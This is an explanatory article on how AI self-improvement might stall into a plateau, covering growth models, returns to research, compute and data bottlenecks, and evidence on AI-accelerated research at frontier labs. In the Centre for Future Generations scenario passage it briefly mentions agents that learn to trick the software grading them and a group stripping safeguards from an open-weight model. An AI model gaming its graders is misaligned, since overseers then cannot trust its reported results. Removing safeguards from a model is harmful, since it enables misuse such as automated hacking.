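# AI safety strategy if superhuman systems plateau instead of exploding

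## What it means for superhuman AI to plateau

A capability plateau is a period in which the strongest AI systems, having passed human level in many fields, stop improving or improve only slowly. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI from causing catastrophe, whether by pursuing aims its developers never intended or through human misuse. Much of the field's strategy assumes instead that AI systems that can do AI research will build better systems, that those will build better ones sooner, and that people will have one short period in which to get the important decisions right. Systems on a plateau could still do enormous damage, but people would have longer to study them, rivals would have longer to catch up with whoever built them first, and safety plans written for rapid progress might no longer fit.

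### The intelligence explosion and the plans built on it

The forecast of an AI explosion dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and that one could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He began the paper from the view that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

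Good's argument leaves out how large each improvement is and how long each round takes. Suppose the first successor gains one unit of ability, the next gains half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, yet the total gain never reaches two units. If the gains are instead one, a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, the total eventually passes every limit, but it takes 31 rounds to pass four units and more than 12,000 to pass ten. At a year per round, that is too slow to call an explosion. For this reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research group Forethought, uses the term recursive self-improvement broadly, to mean AI systems helping to produce more capable AI systems, which then help with the next round. This process might lead to an intelligence explosion, but the term also covers cases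 where the gains quickly fizzle out.

The same study gives reasons why a fast version would be so dangerous. Capabilities would outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. Each release would improve on the last by a larger margin, so nobody could learn from the harms from moderately powerful systems before very powerful ones arrived. A lead of a few months would become a wide gap in ability, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A single system with bad aims could also corrupt every system that came after it. Many safety plans assume these dangers together, with one leading system, little warning and only one chance to get safety right.

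The size of a leading developer's advantage depends on how fast AI improves. Researchers often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If effective compute doubles every three months, a rival three months behind has half as much as the leader. If it doubles every month, the rival has an eighth. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the theoretical maximum at about one doubling a day, which would leave the rival with a negligible fraction of the leader's effective compute. If doubling takes three years, the same rival trails by only about 6 percent. The risk of later systems being corrupted depends less on speed because it requires only that AI systems build other AI systems, though slower development gives people more time to look for tampering.

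### Where AI stands

"Human level" covers a wide range, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines two points on it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. In the paper's example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and an ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. Progress could plateau anywhere between these two points, and it could do so unevenly, because the abilities of AI systems do not improve at the same rate.

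As of December 2026, AI abilities are uneven. AI systems have produced superhuman results in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. On the skills that AI research needs, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are getting better fast and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. The paper comes from METR, a nonprofit that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes people. In November 2025 METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2 hours 42 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI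 Superintelligence?*. On METR's original tasks that length doubled about every four months, and the newest set adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models' judgment lags behind, and Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If progress stopped this month, the world would have AI above human level in some fields and below it in others.

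AI progress has recently sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to this summary, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR has not yet seen a bottleneck. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

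In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. That would require a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. Modellers often summarise the loop's strength as the returns to research, r, the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Davidson thinks both outcomes are still possible, so on his view AI could take over the research without causing an intelligence explosion.

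### Four things a plateau can be

Bounded growth is AI progress that has a ceiling or a limited rate, rather than continuing to accelerate. People use "plateau" loosely for several versions of it, and for some cases where the limit is political.

A plateau could mean a ceiling on capability, a level that AI systems never pass. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to an S-curve, in which growth that looked explosive flattens out as a limiting factor, negligible at first, comes to dominate. Genewein and colleagues think a ceiling at or near human level is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems working together, because people can run such systems faster, copy them exactly and pool what they learn, none of which is possible with brains. The height of the ceiling would instead depend on diminishing returns or on hard limits to effective compute. If physics alone set those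 limits, they would be far off. Forethought estimates, very roughly, that software efficiency could improve by 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first AI at top-human level, about seven of them beyond the efficiency of the human brain. A ceiling reached soon enough to matter for present plans would therefore more likely come from limits on money, energy or data, or from the difficulty of finding new ideas.

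If only the rate of progress is capped, capability can keep rising without end. The natural source of such a cap is the generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement takes, from one system to its improved successor. In 2025 Forethought put the time to train a new leading model at about three months; getting new technology into existing chip factories takes many months, and building new factories takes years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if the generation time never falls below some minimum, capability cannot reach infinity by any fixed date. But if each round multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, growth still outruns any exponential, even when every round takes the same time. Progress therefore stays slow only if the gains per round are also modest.

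Even if the pace of AI progress is capped, the cap might be well above today's pace. Davidson expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster without any further acceleration, and adds that "we can't handle that". That would be bounded growth, but the term "capability plateau" would no longer be useful if it covered two or three years' worth of progress every year, indefinitely.

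A plateau may be only a temporary stall. Forethought describes a "bumpy" path on which a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude of effective compute, which it equates to roughly one more jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On this path, growth picks up again later, once AI designs chips or robots make them. A new method can also end a stall. Genewein and colleagues expect major changes of method to come in response to the limits of the current one, and think these changes are nearly impossible to predict. To people living through it, a stall looks the same as a permanent ceiling. A plan that relies on the ceiling fails when growth resumes, perhaps after years in which everyone has got used to the systems they have.

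Finally, governments or companies could impose a halt. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions limits on monthly capability gains, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks. They say accidents, misuse or public backlash could trigger it, while economic pressure and international rivalry would work against it. Unlike a technical limit, a legal halt binds only developers who comply or can be forced to. It also leaves further progress technically possible, and if chips and ideas accumulate during the halt, progress could be faster afterwards than it was before.

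### The claim that AI never gets there

All four cases start from AI that has already passed human level in many fields. "Plateau" can also refer to the familiar sceptical forecast that AI will not get that far. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, describes that forecast in the "Plateau" scenario of *The future of AI*, in which AI "settles into useful but narrow applications without achieving general intelligence." In this scenario, developers exhaust the high-quality data on the internet, and synthetic data proves a costly and poor substitute. Agents lose track during long tasks and learn to trick the software that grades them. Businesses take years to adopt the technology, and investors lose patience. Capabilities largely flatten by late 2026 in the scenario, but the METR results from November 2026 show that they had not flattened by then.

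The scenario's lessons carry over only in part. Where AI still makes basic reasoning errors, people can usually tell good work from bad, so they rarely face the hardest problem of a superhuman plateau, which is checking work that is better than their own. The lessons about misuse carry over better. In the darker of CFG's two endings, a last, enormous training run succeeds after all. An open-weight developer (one that lets anyone download its models) matches the result four months later, a research collective strips out the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. In that ending, the stall is temporary and is followed by diffusion, the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to followers, open models and ordinary users. Diffusion can happen without superintelligence, and a long plateau allows more time for it.

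### What to ask of any plateau

Two plateaus with the same cause can call for opposite policies. How a plateau affects a particular threat or safety plan depends on how high it is, how fast AI reached it, how long it lasts and how many actors reach it.

The height of a plateau matters mainly because it affects the capability gap, which is how far an AI system's ability exceeds that of the people or AI systems checking its work. The gap affects both oversight, which is checking what a system does and produces well enough to correct it, and control, which is limiting the harm a system can do even if its aims are bad. A single number for height would be misleading, because the risk from a gap depends on how well the work can be checked. A computer can check a superhuman proof line by line, so a large gap in mathematics may be quite safe. Nobody has a comparable checker for a business strategy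 or a plan for the next round of AI research, so a much smaller gap there could leave people approving work they cannot judge.

The speed of AI progress before a plateau determines what people know when the plateau begins. The software explosion in Forethought's bumpy path covers three orders of magnitude, or about ten doublings. At the pace Forethought reported in 2025, that would take about two and a half years, during which people would release, misuse, study and patch several generations of models. If AI-driven research made the same progress in a few months, the plateau would begin with safety tests and laws that date from much weaker systems. Each individual system would be as capable and as dangerous in either case, but after the faster progress people would have to spend the early part of the plateau catching up.

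How far safety work can catch up depends on how long the plateau lasts. A few months might allow one round of emergency repairs. A decade would allow new research, new institutions and long experience with a fixed set of systems before any handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run AI development and make its strategic decisions. The systems would also get cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, and they expect today's abilities to become cheap even without further breakthroughs in frontier capabilities. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and a little under a thousand dollars in ten. Even if the best system were no more capable by the end of a long plateau, vastly more copies of it could be running.

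More actors become involved as costs fall, and their number also depends on what drove AI progress. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also requires better chip technology, power would be shared with countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it requires far more factories, China and the Gulf states may matter more. If only one developer has superhuman AI during the plateau, the main worries are the intentions of that developer and its AI. If fifty do, no single one can easily dominate the others, but safeguards can fail at any of them.

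## How self-improvement runs out

Once AI does the research, each improvement in software adds research labour, but the next improvement usually takes more labour to find. Progress speeds up as long as research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and otherwise slows. Economists had an equation for this problem long before AI could do research, because the same problem arises in human research.

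### The law of motion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas get harder to find and growth depends on adding researchers. Most recent models of self-improvement build on its central equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, or how much useful work the software gets out of a given chip, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by about 52 percent. The exponent β, which is above zero, reflects ideas getting harder to find.

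Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as A rises. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41 percent longer than the one before. Human research has kept up its pace by adding people.

AI research can add labour another way. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With C for the compute that runs them, labour becomes L = CA, and the equation becomes:

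dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If λ is again 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7 percent. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, so the eleventh takes four times as long as the first.

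Even in the slow case, progress never stops. With r at 0.75, efficiency eventually grows as the fifth power of time. Smooth diminishing returns like these slow growth over a long period, but a true ceiling has to have another cause.

The equation also overstates what AI labour can do in two ways. First, it assumes that more researchers can make up for less able ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this assumption some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Second, it assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that implausible, because extra researchers help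 only if the work can be split into useful tasks that people or AI systems can do at the same time and then recombine. It still predicts that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

### Experiments need chips

So far the equation counts chips only as hardware for running AI researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) therefore replace labour with research effort, which combines labour and experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are.

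With chips fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

The last condition would let human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI, and Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible. So if compute and labour are complements, a software intelligence explosion almost certainly ends in a slowdown.

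Self-improvement could still go a long way before it runs out. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's chips, giving labour and compute equal weight. The maximum depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. It is twice today's pace if σ is 0.5, about 6 times at 0.71, 32 times at 0.83 and 1,024 times at 0.91. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would slow progress even with unlimited labour.

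Forethought argues that estimates of σ from the rest of the economy understate what AI labour can do. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. If better algorithms make software twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

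The last point fails if the experiments that matter have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better algorithms increase what research chips and the chips used for those runs can do by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. That is only moderate evidence, since the number of researchers and the total supply of chips rose steeply too, which could have masked the effect of running fewer such experiments. The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale.

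Some algorithms may also be useless without large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With a fixed supply of chips, better algorithms then help only until their quality matches the training compute. Past algorithms favoured large scale, but perhaps only because developers expected more chips every year. A developer limited to its present chips would have reason to look for algorithms that work well at that scale.

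### Tasks that AI cannot do

Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI can do all of the research. AI does a share α of the tasks, people do the rest, and σ now measures how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of it on another. However cheap AI labour becomes, total research effort cannot exceed

L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. If the tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0), people can at best concentrate on the remaining tenth, which multiplies research effort by ten. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. Automating 99 percent of the tasks raises these limits to a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold, so the last few tasks matter far more than the first ninety percent.

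In this model, an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to learn new tasks quickly enough, and extra progress on one cannot make up for too little on the other. If AI gets more efficient but learns new tasks too slowly, people become the bottleneck. If it learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and research effort can never exceed the human researchers plus the AI labour those chips supply. AI doesn't have to learn every task, provided that the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model of several research sectors.

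In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) gives a reason to expect the human share to shrink slowly. AI agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. Lambert expects this kind of friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Uneven abilities can also cause what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Imagine that training a model takes two steps, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only the first. Even if AI cut the first step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so AI would have only doubled overall efficiency. Progress would look explosive until the first step needed almost no compute, and would then slow to the pace at which people improve the second. In a stall like this, hiring more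 human researchers or teaching AI to improve the second step speeds up progress again.

### Training data run short

Models learn from examples, and after 2028 the internet will probably no longer supply new data fast enough to sustain AI progress even at today's pace, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems more capable than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome the shortage by having models attempt problems, checking the answers automatically and training on the results. Algorithms that let a model learn more from the same data can also help.

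Agents can check much of AI research automatically by changing a training program and measuring what happens. In biology, getting the answer may require a slow and costly experiment. A data shortage could therefore hold back other abilities while self-improvement continues. Cunningham and colleagues model this case by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and they find that the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones. Only some fields would then plateau. Mathematics and software would keep advancing, while medicine would advance only as fast as laboratories and clinical trials could supply new results.

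### Rounds that cannot get shorter

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice, a new idea first has to go through coding, testing and often a training run. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead models self-improvement as a series of rounds, each with its own gain in capability and its own generation time.

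The paper's main theorem concerns a singularity, which in mathematics means that a quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. Capability does this if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

If the first round of self-improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths still shrink towards zero, but their total is infinite. Capability then can't become infinite in finite time, so there is no singularity, even if the gains grow astronomically from round to round. When the total time is finite, even diminishing gains produce a singularity, as long as they add up to infinity.

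Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The theorem matters because it shows how much extreme acceleration depends on shorter rounds, and rounds probably cannot shrink forever. According to Chan and colleagues, the biggest obstacle is probably the length of training runs, although developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes 90 days, each later round takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and each round raises capability by 50 percent. If rounds kept getting shorter forever, infinitely many would fit into 900 days. But if no round can take less than 30 days, the rounds reach that floor after about 20 months. Growth then stops accelerating and holds at about 140-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year when rounds took 90 days.

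Ord thinks that an intelligence explosion might go through these phases:

0. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly the historical pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs.
2. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth continues at a faster but steady exponential rate.
3. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off, which completes an S-curve.

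The ceiling in the last phase might come from silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data rather than from a limit on intelligence itself. In that case, a different technology could raise it. Self-improvement could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

### A worked example

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) offers a model simple enough to run by hand. The model starts when AI takes over all the research at one company, and it assumes the company's chips stay fixed. Labour and experimental compute combine with σ = 1, so the fixed chips slow the research without capping it. The returns to research are then r = λα/β, where α is now the weight of labour in research, and p = λα measures how strongly additional AI labour speeds up research.

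Each step of the calculation is one doubling of software, followed by two updates:

- New doubling time = old doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
- New r = old r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings from start to ceiling)

The first line restates the law of motion. Each doubling is faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. The second line adds a ceiling by lowering r in equal steps until it reaches zero.

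The example below uses these inputs:

- Before automation, software doubled every 3 months.
- Automation makes progress 8 times faster at once, so the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days.
- p is 0.3, from λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5.
- Software can improve by 10 orders of magnitude, which is 33 doublings (10 ÷ log₁₀ 2 = 33.2, rounded down).
- r starts at either 0.7 or 1.2, the latter being Forethought's median.

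| | Starting r = 0.7 | Starting r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest doubling | 11.4 days (the first) | 10.1 days (the seventh) |
| Doublings completed after 6 months | 9 | 16 |
| After 12 months | 12 | 22 |
| After 24 months | 15 | 26 |
| After 48 months | 18 | 27 |
| When doublings start to take over 3 months again | Month 12.6 | Month 15.2 |

With a starting r of 1.2, progress accelerates only briefly. Each doubling lowers r by about 0.036, so r is 1.02 after five doublings and 0.98 after six. The pace peaks only 13 percent above its starting level, and most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. Higher returns matter mainly because they sustain that pace for longer. In the first year, software improves about 4-million-fold with the higher returns and about 4,000-fold with the lower ones. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so these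 gains equal about 2.8 and 1.5 years of total AI progress at the earlier rate. In both cases, software is improving more slowly after 16 months than it did before automation.

The results depend heavily on how far software is from its ceiling. The example measures that distance in doublings of software, but Forethought estimates it in training efficiency, and treats one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software. The same 10 orders of magnitude would then be 66 doublings of software. In that case, returns that start at 1.2 fall to 1 after 11 doublings, the first year brings 31 doublings instead of 22, and the old pace returns only after about 25 months. The steady decline in r is also a guess, and Forethought says it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is close to its limit, or collapse early because the remaining improvements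 need enormous experiments.

The basic model also sets no minimum generation time. If training runs still took three months, the 16 doublings in the first six months would have to fit into two runs or come from improvements that need no new run. Forethought tested a variant in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training, and the results barely changed. But that variant lets training time keep halving whenever the pace of progress doubles, so it does not test the effect of a hard minimum.

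### Chips after a software stall

The example holds chips fixed to isolate software, but developers would keep buying more. If compute limits research effort, more chips raise the limit. Under the law of motion, software's growth rate then settles at λ/β times that of chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, software would double about every six months, and effective compute, which combines chips and software, about every three. Such a compute limit would end the acceleration, but people outside the industry might not notice a stall.

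Extra chips help research less if experiments are informative only near the scale of the largest training runs. When developers use new chips to make those runs larger, each experiment has to grow too, so the number they can run stays the same. The larger training runs still produce more capable models, so progress continues but depends more on spending and less on new ideas.

Better AI could also speed up the supply of chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes two feedback loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it expands chip production, and rates each as more likely than the software loop to sustain acceleration by itself. Both are slower than the software loop because chip factories take time to build. AI can also feed growth through the economy. In the model from Davidson and colleagues, higher output pays for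 more research, which adds to the effect of AI's own research contributions. A stall in software progress might therefore last only until new chip factories open.

For AI progress to stay flat, the supply of chips would have to stop growing too. Cunningham and colleagues say this could happen because of shortages of power or capital, or because the economy grows too slowly to keep paying for larger investments. Local opposition is already having some effect, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

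## Evidence on whether self-improvement will stall

In the equations for self-improvement, whether progress stalls depends mostly on the returns to research (r), how easily research labour can replace experimental compute (σ), and how far software is from its limits. Researchers have estimated r and σ from company records, but the distance to the limits is largely a guess. More direct evidence has been available since late 2026, because AI now does enough of the work at leading companies for outsiders to look for its effect on the pace of progress.

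### Can labour replace experiments?

When chips get cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies buy more computing power per researcher. How much more they buy shows how easily one can replace the other, which is measured by σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold of 1 that makes a software explosion plausible. When they changed one assumption, it fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

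The assumption is about what researchers need from chips. If they need raw computing power, the relevant price fell steeply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power, as buyers do with a substitute. If researchers instead need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the relevant price rose, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which buyers do only when they cannot easily replace what is getting more expensive.

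Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The −0.10 estimate therefore depends on an input, the number of near-frontier experiments, that is constant by assumption. The 2.58 estimate uses better data, but adjusting for the size of training runs changed the result enormously, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

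The data also come from a period when people chose the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI chooses them better. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This result bears on the pessimistic case, which assumes that AI is no better than people at learning from small experiments. But eight tasks are a small sample, and none shows whether the same skill works on experiments at the scale of a new frontier model.

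### Are the returns above one?

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance fell about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate is just above 1, so progress would accelerate.

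In Tadepalli's model, AI also has to learn new research tasks fast enough. Nobody has a full list of those tasks, so the paper uses METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. If long tasks are as common in research as in METR's test set, each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. The resulting returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

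Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on how wide each range is and the data come from before AI did much of the research.

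Other estimates of r come from fields where researchers have tracked software for longer. Tadepalli lists them, including a chess estimate by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and two by Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Source | What it measures | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
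| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and the rest include 1. The central estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff but not the chips used for experiments and training. If experiments matter as much as staff, and research chips grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips (about 3.3-fold a year), then much of the past progress was due to chips. The same efficiency data then give an r of only about 0.45 for AI labour working with a fixed stock of chips, or about 0.6 if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Other choices raise r. For example, it rises from 1.07 to 1.36 when efficiency is measured only by the fall in the cost of running models, which Tadepalli considers the most relevant measure.

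The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical, and argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its proponents have not given enough evidence for it. Thorstad points out that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits exist. Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

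The transistor example is weaker evidence for the sceptical case than it seems. Over about four decades, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, so r was far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find.

Thorstad argues more convincingly that an explosion in effective compute might bring only steady gains in intelligence. In chess and weather forecasting, computing power has grown exponentially while results have improved by roughly steady steps. But whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how much research each step makes possible. Davidson notes that a moderate recent rise in benchmark scores went with a large rise in research labour. Steady gains in measured ability can therefore still make self-improvement accelerate, at least over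 the range seen so far.

### How far software could go

Even with r above 1, an explosion ends when software can't improve any further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software improvements could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, with further gains from making better chips and more of them. The software estimate is an informed guess and could easily be off by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

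How returns fall as software nears its limit is just as uncertain. Thirteen orders of magnitude are about 43 doublings. If r declines in equal steps to zero over those doublings, a starting value of 1.2 drops below 1 after eight of them, and Tadepalli's 1.07 drops below 1 after three. Progress would then stop accelerating with almost all of the possible improvement still unrealized. No data yet show whether returns would fall this steadily.

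In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different guesses for its inputs. They put about 60 percent on more than three years' worth of AI progress happening within one year, and about 20 percent on more than ten years' worth. Both figures assume that AI has already taken over AI research.

Much of the 60 percent chance consists of futures in which a year of very fast progress ends in a plateau or something close to one, rather than an explosion that keeps accelerating. In the earlier worked example with returns of 1.2, software made almost three years of progress in the first year, and a slightly larger initial jump would have pushed it past three. Yet a few months later, it was improving more slowly than before automation.

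### Anthropic's faster progress

METR, an outside group, estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic, a leading lab. From August to October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result is that an index combining many benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

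The estimate depends on how the data are analyzed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that share because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says most of the evidence its team found most informative was redacted.

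Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, offer a rival explanation. Epoch AI found that AI progress had already accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of these models. The pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when they arrived in 2024, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and might be the same improvement arriving a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that METR's data also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

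METR accepts part of this, since it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If a new training method caused the speedup, the pace should hold steady or fall in 2027, because the method raises speed only once. If AI labour caused it and returns are high enough, the pace should keep rising as models improve. Another year of data from several companies would distinguish the two explanations much better than another analysis of the same scores.

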